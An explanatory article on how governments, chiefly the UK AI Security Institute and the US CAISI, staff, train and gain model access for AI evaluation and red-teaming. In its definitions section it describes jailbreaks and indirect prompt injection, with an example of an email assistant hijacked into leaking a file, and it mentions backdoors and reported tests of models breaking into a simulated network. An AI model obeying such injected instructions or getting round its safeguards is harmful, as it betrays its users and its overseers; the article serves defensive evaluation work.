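# How Governments Build the Capacity to Evaluate AI Systems and Find Their Security Weaknesses

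## What government AI evaluation is and who does it

In government AI evaluation, public offices test AI models and products. Their staff give a model tasks and score the results, attack it to find weaknesses, and report to ministers, agencies and developers, and sometimes to the public. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded a testing office in 2023. Neither office is a regulator or licenses models, and companies that let them test a model before its release do so voluntarily. Since November 2024, nine countries and the European Union have worked together on testing methods in an international network.

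### The basic terms

An AI model is a trained network, stored as a large file of numbers called "parameters" or "weights", that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An AI system is the model together with its tools, instructions, filters and interface. For example, America.gov, the federal information portal that President Trump unveiled in September 2026, is a system that runs on Google's model Gemini and xAI's model Grok, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Evaluators distinguish between models and systems because a result for one may not hold for the other. A filter can block a dangerous answer that the model alone would have given, while connecting the model to a mailbox can create a new security weakness.

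An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, email or a command line. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, wrote in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop for goods, and that they can work for hours without supervision.

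A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. A simple one might have 300 programming problems with automatically checked solutions, so a model that solves 240 scores 80%. The score also depends on the tester, because a poorly written prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model fail. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the test measures the best the model can do.

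Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave, either with the owner's permission or on the tester's own copy. For example, a tax office might ask a team to spend a week trying to extract other people's records from its chatbot. Red-teamers often target a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from helping with harmful requests. One example is a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block, such as a prompt that gets working malware from a chatbot that normally declines to write it.

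In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads, and the agent does the attacker's task. For example, an assistant asked to summarize its owner's email might send a confidential file to a stranger because of text in one of the messages. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Testers report the attack success rate, the share of test scenarios in which an attack achieves its goal, so 20 successes in 50 scenarios is a rate of 40%. The industry's own trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, listed prompt injection among the risks of agents in a November 2025 paper, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

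An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is an example. Such models appeal to offices and firms with data too sensitive to send to an outside vendor. They are also easier to evaluate, since a testing office can download a copy without asking the developer. But anyone can also modify their copy, including its safeguards.

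### Why governments do not leave testing to developers

National security is the best reason for governments to test AI models that developers already test themselves. A company can find out whether its model answers questions about pathogens, but it is badly placed to judge how much those answers would help a hostile state or a terrorist group, because part of the relevant knowledge is secret. In May 2026 CAISI, the US testing centre at NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government may take part. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose, which lets evaluators measure what a model can do and not only what its filters let through. By then CAISI had completed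 more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST gave that number without listing the models or the results, so it shows little beyond the fact that CAISI is running tests and has access to models.

Testing domestic models also gives advance notice about foreign ones. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that, while American developers lead, the risks in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, in cyber capabilities, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A few months' warning is useful to someone defending a hospital network, but a government gets it only by testing the leading models when they appear.

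Governments also evaluate AI systems because they buy them. A developer tests its model for general use, but does not test a benefits office's assistant, which uses that office's own records and instructions. According to NIST, CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, under which it will support evaluation during procurement for the government's USAi platform.

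Governments also have reason to test foreign models, which citizens, firms and sometimes officials use whether or not anyone in government has examined them. A foreign developer may have no agreement with the testing government, and its documentation would be unlikely to disclose anything harmful it had built in. CAISI has therefore tested Chinese models itself, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

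Official evaluators are still not fully independent. A government can choose and score its own tests of a closed model, but it needs the developer's cooperation to begin. When CAISI's director, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements, he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential, but his centre gets access to unreleased models through those same agreements.

### The offices and their changing names

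The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (both abbreviated UK AISI). It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Despite the new name, its list of research still includes the standard safety topics of alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend, and control, which means preventing harm even from a model that nobody can fully trust.

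The American office also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, under the Biden administration. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a House Science Committee hearing charter (2026). The Commerce Department wanted it to "identify vulnerabilities and threats" in US and foreign systems, as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Its full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order of 29 September 2026. In the order, which the Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, President Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" but keep the existing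 legal definition. Evaluations from the fifteen months before the order carry the name CAISI, which is also handier.

The latest renaming barely changed the centre's tasks. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows US science and technology policy, reproduced the June 2025 list, which begins with guidelines and best practices "to measure and improve the security of AI systems". The list on the centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, begins the same way but replaces "AI" with "SI". CAISI is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversaries' systems.

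CAISI is also tasked with representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and with helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. The office that compares American with Chinese models also has a duty to promote the American side. This is a good reason to want its test design and numbers along with its conclusions, though the duty does not make the measurements wrong.

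In late May 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, which became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium "to reflect the group's newly expanded goals" (The National, 2026). Those goals include innovation and adoption, though the consortium's six task groups still work on measurement science and evaluation.

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the aim as rigorous and comparable methods for assessing what AI systems can do and what risks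 they carry. Members share technical knowledge and have run joint testing exercises. They can probably agree on measurement more easily than on regulation. The EU regulates AI by statute and the US government campaigns against such regulation, but both would benefit from better tests of how easily an AI agent can be hijacked.

### What the US Action Plan asks for

The Action Plan of July 2025 is the fullest statement of the American mandate. Its items on evaluation are scattered among its three pillars, which cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

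CAISI is to evaluate frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day, for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons are to help. CAISI is also to work with national security agencies to assess "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy, including possible backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. The assessments should cover the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition.

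The wording calls for comparing the capabilities of both sides' systems, but for searching only adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. Under an earlier item, CAISI would study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves publication to the government's discretion. To find security weaknesses in AI systems more generally, the White House proposes a red-teaming exercise, which it calls a "hackathon". The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, the National Science Foundation and academic partners would recruit university talent to test systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use, and security vulnerabilities.

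NIST and CAISI are to publish guidelines and resources to help other government agencies conduct their own evaluations, both for "their distinct missions and operations" and for compliance with existing law. CAISI is also to convene meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to share what they have learned about building evaluations. This modest division of labour is sensible because a central office can teach a veterans' hospital how to test a system, but the hospital's staff know better what a harmful mistake would look like there.

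These evaluation items are policy recommendations with no budget and, apart from the twice-yearly meetings, no timetable. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations had made publicly verifiable progress by 27 August 2026. That figure includes unfinished work and covers subjects from energy to applications, so it reveals little about evaluation in particular. The policy has at least lasted. In a June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and called for agencies to coordinate on the security questions that advanced AI raises, and voluntary testing is consistent with both positions.

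### What an office needs before it can test

To evaluate AI systems and find their weaknesses, a government needs not only a mandate but also people, access to the systems, a platform, methods, partners, and a way to get those weaknesses fixed.

An evaluation office first needs staff who can write a test, attack a system and recognise a misleading score, because everything else depends on their judgement. The White House asks federal agencies to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers, and UK AISI advertises that it employs senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The office also needs access to a working copy of the model or a connection to it, preferably before release and with the option of switching safeguards off. Without this access, staff can test only what the public already has.

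The platform is the set of computers and software on which staff can run a model or an agent without leaking secrets or damaging anything outside the platform. The Action Plan is vaguer about this than it first appears. It includes AI "testbeds", but mainly as places where researchers pilot new systems and bring them to market, and it calls for classified computing to support secure AI work in general.

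Methods are the benchmarks, red-teaming procedures and statistics that make results meaningful to people who did not take part in the evaluation. They are still being developed. In November 2026, NIST asked for public comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

Partners supply what one office lacks, whether that is weapons knowledge from another agency, research from a university, or a second set of results from a foreign government. The Action Plan emphasizes cooperation between agencies but has no item on testing models jointly with allied governments, even though the US had helped found the Network eight months earlier.

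After testers find a weakness, someone has to receive the report, fix the problem, and let the testers try again. The Action Plan calls for agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate", through the existing channels for ordinary software flaws. It also calls for the Department of Homeland Security to issue guidance on fixing them, but it does not require developers to fix anything. NIST likewise describes the product improvements that result from CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary.

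## Recruiting and training evaluators

When governments began testing AI models, they had very few people with the skills to evaluate them. Ian Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the UK's technology department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023 to chair the body that became UK AISI. The UK has since concentrated on hiring specialists. The US hires them too, but it also pools experts from its defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies. Both governments have courses or exercises for existing officials, though there is little evidence so far that these improve evaluations.

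### The roles in an evaluation team

An evaluation engineer turns a question, such as whether a model can find software flaws, into tasks that a computer can run and score. The engineer has to write reliable software, connect the model to its tools, and notice when a low score comes from a broken tool rather than a weak model. In January 2024 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory circulated job descriptions for UK AISI, in which research engineers would develop testing tools and work inside every research team. *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a job advertisement from the US centre CAISI, requires at least a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software engineering and does not accept education as a substitute.

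A subject specialist understands the harm a test is about. A chemist, for instance, can tell whether a fluent answer about a toxic compound would work in a laboratory or contains a mistake that would ruin the attempt. The specialist doesn't need to program, but must be able to turn this knowledge into a marking guide that others can apply.

An attack tester looks for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards or hijack an agent. This takes persistence and usually some programming, because testers often automate the search. The tester also has to stay within what the system's owner has permitted and record each attack precisely enough for the developer to reproduce it.

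A statistician decides how many tasks a test needs and how often to repeat them, and works out whether a four-point difference between two models' scores could be due to chance. When people grade the answers, the statistician also checks how consistent their grading is. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists new statistical methods for evaluator reliability among UK AISI's achievements of the year.

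The writer for decision-makers has to explain a result to someone who may read one page and then act on it. A summary such as "The model failed our biology test" could mean either that the model lacked the knowledge to help a terrorist or that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping one. Ilott and Leung stressed in *Our First Year* that UK AISI's tests are not government safety certificates, and a good writer keeps that limit in the summary even when a minister would prefer a simple yes or no.

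The mix of skills an office needs depends on the tests it runs. Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, described automated benchmarks that put hundreds of questions to a model. Once someone has written the questions, these are mostly engineering work. For red-teaming, the institute has threat experts work through scenarios with the model in depth. It also runs uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials. Novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure whether the AI helped them. These studies need a statistician from the start. The institute spent thousands of hours building its first sets of tests.

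In a small office, one person may do several of these jobs. CAISI's advertisement combines designing evaluations, running experiments, maintaining software and briefing officials in a single post. This can work, but the person who wrote a test shouldn't be the only one to judge its results, because people are bad at spotting flaws in their own marking guides.

### Hiring specialists

UK AISI had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Late that year, in *Invited Talk 7* at a red-teaming workshop, Kaufmann (2024) put its technical hires at about 60. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), reported in its annual report for the year to March 2026 that the institute had over 100 technical staff. "Researchers" and "technical staff" may not cover the same jobs, so the growth is approximate.

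The institute could not easily have grown this fast under ordinary civil service rules, which require a fair and open competition for each job. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can exempt appointments from open competition under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act if the needs of the service justify it. DSIT argued that it had to set up the team quickly and could not find the skills elsewhere in government.

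For senior posts, the Commission normally approves each exemption individually. After the institute approached the Commission in 2024, it piloted "Class Approvals", which give the institute permission to make several appointments of a defined type before the candidates are known. In return, the institute must hold technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its appointees. The Commission began with a few posts, raised the department's allowance as the reports came in, and then offered the arrangement to other organisations. Its account doesn't include hiring times, so it is unclear how much faster the institute now recruits.

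The regulator, the Civil Service Commission, also publishes senior appointments. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists fifteen posts at the institute for April to September 2025. Seven have engineering titles, and the rest include a head of testing, a senior research scientist, a data scientist and a chief information security officer. Pay Band 2 is the level of a civil service director, so the institute was paying some software engineers about as much as officials who run directorates. All fifteen were 24-month temporary appointments.

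To reach such salaries, the institute adds a technical allowance to civil service pay. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for research on controlling agents, lists total pay starting at £65,000 to £75,000, of which £39,850 is base salary. At the top level, total pay is £145,000, with £74,605 in base salary and a £70,395 allowance. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary only. At the top level that is about £21,600 a year, roughly half of what it would be on total pay.

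AI companies pay far more than the UK's AI Security Institute. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, in The Indian Express, reports that institute staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000, and that many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a government "tour of duty". People will probably accept such a pay cut more readily for two years than for ten. The institute seems aware of the problem. Its 2026 advertisement, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, sought someone to work on allowances and on keeping "globally scarce talent".

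According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, candidates for its technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and then have two to four interviews. The assessments give the institute direct evidence of whether candidates can do the work. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser there, argued in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that more usual civil service methods, such as hiding candidates' names and using standardised panels, can make niche technical talent harder to identify. This is plausible, because a panel that doesn't know a candidate's name can't look up their published research or code.

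The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but not all of them can do classified work. The two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten. A specialist who has just moved to the UK can therefore start on unclassified tests but may wait years to see the intelligence that explains why a test matters. Wallich complained that these restrictions keep experts from sharing what they know in classified settings, and he also criticised rigid promotion structures.

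In the US, CAISI advertised its post under direct-hire authority, which NIST uses for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, so it doesn't have to rank applicants or give preference to veterans. It can extend the appointment to a total of up to four years without another competition, twice the length of a British 24-month term. However, a new recruit may have to serve a one-year trial and then leave unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest".

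More money may not quickly solve a staff shortage. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for its institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The following month Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warned the institute against overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder or leading the public sector's adoption of AI.

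### Pooling experts across agencies

A testing office can draw on nuclear physicists and virologists who already work elsewhere in government, many of whom have been vetted. In November 2024 the US office that became CAISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members from four other departments: the Defense Department, with the National Security Agency and its digital and AI office; the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories; Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and the health department, through the National Institutes of Health.

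These agencies agreed to contribute expertise, equipment and other resources, develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The subjects include nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. For example, a weapons laboratory might write the questions and mark the answers, while CAISI's engineers run the model. This would spare CAISI from having to employ a weapons designer and the laboratory from having to learn how to run the model.

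In return, the taskforce aims to pass findings to national security partners for use in their own work, according to NIST (2026) slides for an advisory committee. In the same slides, NIST described CAISI as a central hub for testing within the government. When it announced the May agreements with developers, NIST (2026) said that agency evaluators regularly comment on CAISI's work through the taskforce.

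TRAINS is harder to assess than UK AISI's hiring. In May 2026, NIST counted participants from more than 10 agencies, but its March slides list only six members, not counting CISA, which they list under Homeland Security. The taskforce may have grown, or NIST may have counted differently. More importantly, NIST described the members and goals in both documents but didn't give the number of people or hours involved, so readers can't distinguish an agency that sends one person to a monthly meeting from one that lends ten full-time evaluators.

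A weakness of pooling is that the experts still work for their own agencies. If a power company suffers a cyberattack, CISA will want its people back. A taskforce of weapons and security experts also can't replace the engineers who run the models, so CAISI still has to recruit engineers.

Governments can also lend evaluators to each other. The UK's 2024 partnership with Canada was meant to help their institutes second staff to each other, and its May 2026 agreement with Australia "opens the door" to staff exchanges, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The governments announced these exchanges only as possibilities. Staff also learn from foreign colleagues during joint tests.

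### Courses and exercises for officials

Officials who buy or supervise AI systems may have to commission a test or read its results, though most will never become full-time evaluators. Graduate School USA's *AI Red Teaming and Assurance Course (Self-Paced)* is for federal staff in this position. It takes 12 hours, costs $1,049, and combines online lessons with live support. Participants learn how to try to break an AI system and then how to gather evidence that it is trustworthy enough to use.

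A twelve-hour course is long enough to teach officials what a jailbreak is and let them try some simple attacks. It is very short compared with the year of specialised experience that CAISI requires of new technical staff, and it should not qualify anyone to approve a benefits system alone. The course's stated aim is also slightly worrying, because an evaluator must be equally ready to gather evidence that a system is not good enough. Officials will need some practice in reporting such evidence to managers who have already paid for the system.

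Larger programmes teach AI in general. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and the General Services Administration run a training series for US government employees. In 2024 it had eight sessions on technical foundations, public-sector uses and reducing risks, and more than 3,500 people enrolled, according to HAI's *Empowering Policymakers*. In the UK, Wallich and a colleague at AISI developed training that has reached over 400 civil servants. Wallich cited it as an example of how governments teach officials the basics of what the most capable models can do.

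Imperial College London's *From Theory to Practice* describes a fellowship for 20 British civil servants. Participants discussed how prompts and further training improve a model's reasoning, and heard from the government's AI incubator and its Evaluation Task Force about how to evaluate whether an AI tool has the effect its buyers wanted. This skill is useful, but it differs from security testing, which would check, for example, whether a chatbot that halves a tax office's waiting times could also give one taxpayer's records to another.

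UK AISI also teaches through exercises. Its director, Beaumont, reported several exercises and briefings in 2025 to help national security partners and other parts of government plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. He gave no details of the scenarios or the number of participants.

Much more is known about three exercises that the institute developed with the research organisation RAND Europe and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played cabinet members. In the first round, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed the model's developer, so acting against the company meant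 admitting a mistake. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the ministers lost their influence over FlowGPT's developer.

The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about whether they were facing one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and afterwards they named independent technical capacity to evaluate AI as a priority. This conclusion deserves some caution because the organisers, one of which was a government evaluation institute, had written a scenario in which no trustworthy independent assessment existed. Still, someone who has had to make decisions without a reliable evaluation, even in a game, is likely to ask better questions about the next evaluation they receive.

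### Training graders to apply the same standard

Evaluators often have to read a transcript, the record of what a model wrote and did, and decide whether the model broke a rule. Two graders who interpret the rule differently will report different results for the same model. A trainer can measure this disagreement with a simple exercise, illustrated below with invented figures.

Two trainees independently label the same 100 transcripts. Trainee A flags 30 as violations and trainee B flags 25. They agree on 20 violations and 65 non-violations:

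| | B flags a violation | B flags none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags a violation | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A flags none | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Their raw agreement is (20 + 65) / 100, or 85%, but they would often have agreed even if they had labelled at random. If A flagged a random 30% of the transcripts and B flagged a random 25%, both would flag 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of them and both would pass 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, so they would agree on 60% by chance.

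Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that the graders could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

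The correction matters most when violations are rare. Suppose A had flagged 8 transcripts and B had flagged 9, with only one in common. Both would have passed 84, so their raw agreement would again be 85%. But chance alone would give about 84.4%, so kappa would be only 0.04, which means the two trainees would have almost no shared idea of what a violation is.

After finding a kappa of 0.63, the trainer should look at the 15 transcripts on which the trainees disagreed. A alone flagged 10 of them and B alone flagged the other 5, so A may be stricter. To find the cause, the trainer asks each trainee to explain their labels before the two discuss them. If A counts it as a violation when an agent starts a harmful task and then stops, but B does not, the marking guide is unclear and the trainer rewrites it with an example. If B overlooked a step in a long transcript, B needs practice and the guide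 can stay as it is.

Then both trainees label a new set of transcripts, since relabeling the old ones would partly test their memory. The trainer also compares their labels with those of an experienced evaluator, because two trainees can agree and both be wrong. Checking a sample of the 85 transcripts on which they agreed is also worthwhile for the same reason.

With only a hundred transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from about 0.45 to 0.80 by a standard approximation, so a rise to 0.70 in the next round could easily be luck. A would report that the model broke the rule in 30% of cases and B in 25%, so if each graded a different model, a five-point gap between the models might come entirely from the graders.

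### Evidence that training improves evaluations

There is very little evidence on whether training produces better evaluators. Stanford HAI's figure of 3,500 is for enrolment, and Wallich's 400 is the number of civil servants his training reached. Shamir and colleagues reported what officials discussed and what they wanted afterwards, but didn't measure whether the officials made better decisions. None of this shows whether participants could find more weaknesses, grade more consistently or spot a misleading score.

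The evidence on hiring is somewhat better, though indirect. UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to Ilott and Leung, and DSIT's 2025–26 annual report put the total at more than 30. An office with one AI researcher could hardly have tested that many. But the institute's funding and access to models grew along with its staff, and the number of models tested doesn't measure how well the staff tested them.

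An agency could test whether a course works without much difficulty. It could randomly choose half of its applicants to take the course first, then give everyone the same AI system, in which the trainers had planted ten weaknesses. It would count the weaknesses each group found and the false alarms each raised, then test both groups again six months later. UK AISI already runs similar trials to see whether AI helps novices with harmful tasks, so it could use the same method to evaluate its own teaching.

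## Getting access to the models

Even well-trained evaluators can only test the version of a model they can access. In the US and the UK, testing offices get access by agreement with developers, who are free to refuse. The European Union has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026, and this difference mattered in practice that autumn, during a dispute between the British and American governments.

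### Levels of access

An evaluator's access can range from using the same product as everyone else to having a complete copy of the model. In the table below, an "interface" can be a chat window or an API, a connection that lets an evaluator's software send a model thousands of questions automatically.

| Access | What an evaluator can measure | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the released system, and how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks | What the model could do without safeguards, and whether the developer changed the system partway through the test |
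| Early interface, before release | The same things, while the developer still has time to fix a weakness | How the released system will behave, if the developer changes it after the test |
| Version with reduced safeguards | Whether the model can do dangerous tasks that the public system refuses | How well the public system's safeguards work |
| Full weights | How the model works internally, and what a thief could make it do by retraining a stolen copy | How the developer's own filters and tools change its behaviour, unless the developer supplies those too |

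An office usually needs more than one kind of access. Suppose a model answers none of 100 questions about producing a toxin when an evaluator asks through the public interface. The model may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may be working. If a version without safeguards answers 70 of the questions correctly, the evaluator knows that the safeguards are keeping those answers from the public, and should then try to break the safeguards on the public version. With the full weights, the evaluator could also find out how much retraining it takes to remove the safeguards.

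A test result is easy to misread without knowing what level of access the testers had. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published tests in which two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The models ran without their safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Both accounts can be true, because the institute measured what the model can do without safeguards, while OpenAI was describing the version it gives customers. A hospital therefore can't use the test to judge how much help a criminal with an ordinary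 OpenAI account would get.

Developers can also see what happens on their own servers. A company that logs an evaluator's questions could learn which weaknesses the government is looking for, or even train its next model on the test. Some questions about weapons are themselves secret. In March 2026 CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). An office with the full weights could run the model on its own computers, where the developer wouldn't see the questions. But developers have good reason to hesitate to share the weights, because anyone who stole the office's copy would have the model permanently.

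### The American agreements

CAISI's predecessor announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

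The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. Tests after release matter because developers keep changing their products and users keep finding new jailbreaks. Developers often remove safeguards for CAISI, and the tests can take place in classified settings. This lets a weapons expert from another agency ask classified questions of a model that won't refuse them, which would be impossible through a public interface.

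NIST's May count of more than 40 evaluations doesn't separate tests done before a model's release from those done after. The announcement also didn't mention access to weights or any duty on developers to delay a release if CAISI finds something alarming. It didn't mention a minimum time for testing either, so testing before release could last two days or two months.

Outsiders know even less about the White House's own arrangement, a voluntary framework that supports Trump's executive order of 2 June and gives the federal government priority access to frontier models. The administration has kept the text confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president on 9 September to publish it. The request is reasonable, because publishing the terms would let Congress and other countries see who gets a model first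 without requiring the government to publish any test results.

### Britain's access dispute in 2026

UK AISI also depends on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But when an MP asked in January whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given the institute early access to their latest models, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a "running commentary", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

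The US government had just shown how quickly it could cut off foreign users. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees in the US. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

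The dispute over testing began with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only. UK AISI did not get access, and so for the first time missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, told the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

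On 24 September Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The sources attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House didn't immediately respond, according to Bloomberg's article, carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The report is probably right, since it has sources in both governments, but the British government's public statement neither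 confirmed nor denied it.

It is less clear that the request explains the missing Mythos 5.1. Mint inferred that Anthropic was following it, but the press accounts don't date the request. According to a Greek news report, Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, Anthropic explained that it had started with US organisations and was working with the US government to widen access. If the policy really covered every new frontier model, as the US official described it, UK AISI presumably received GPT-6 Astra only after the Americans had finished with it.

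The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Reuters could not immediately reach Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In a speech the next day, Narayan said Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, NDTV Profit reported. He also confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

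Narayan's statement doesn't confirm that the institute had regained access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The reported request concerned those two companies, but the only model he named was Google's. As The Indian Express pointed out, ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so he had no need to list what it had regained. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in December are better evidence that OpenAI, at least, was again sharing models before release.

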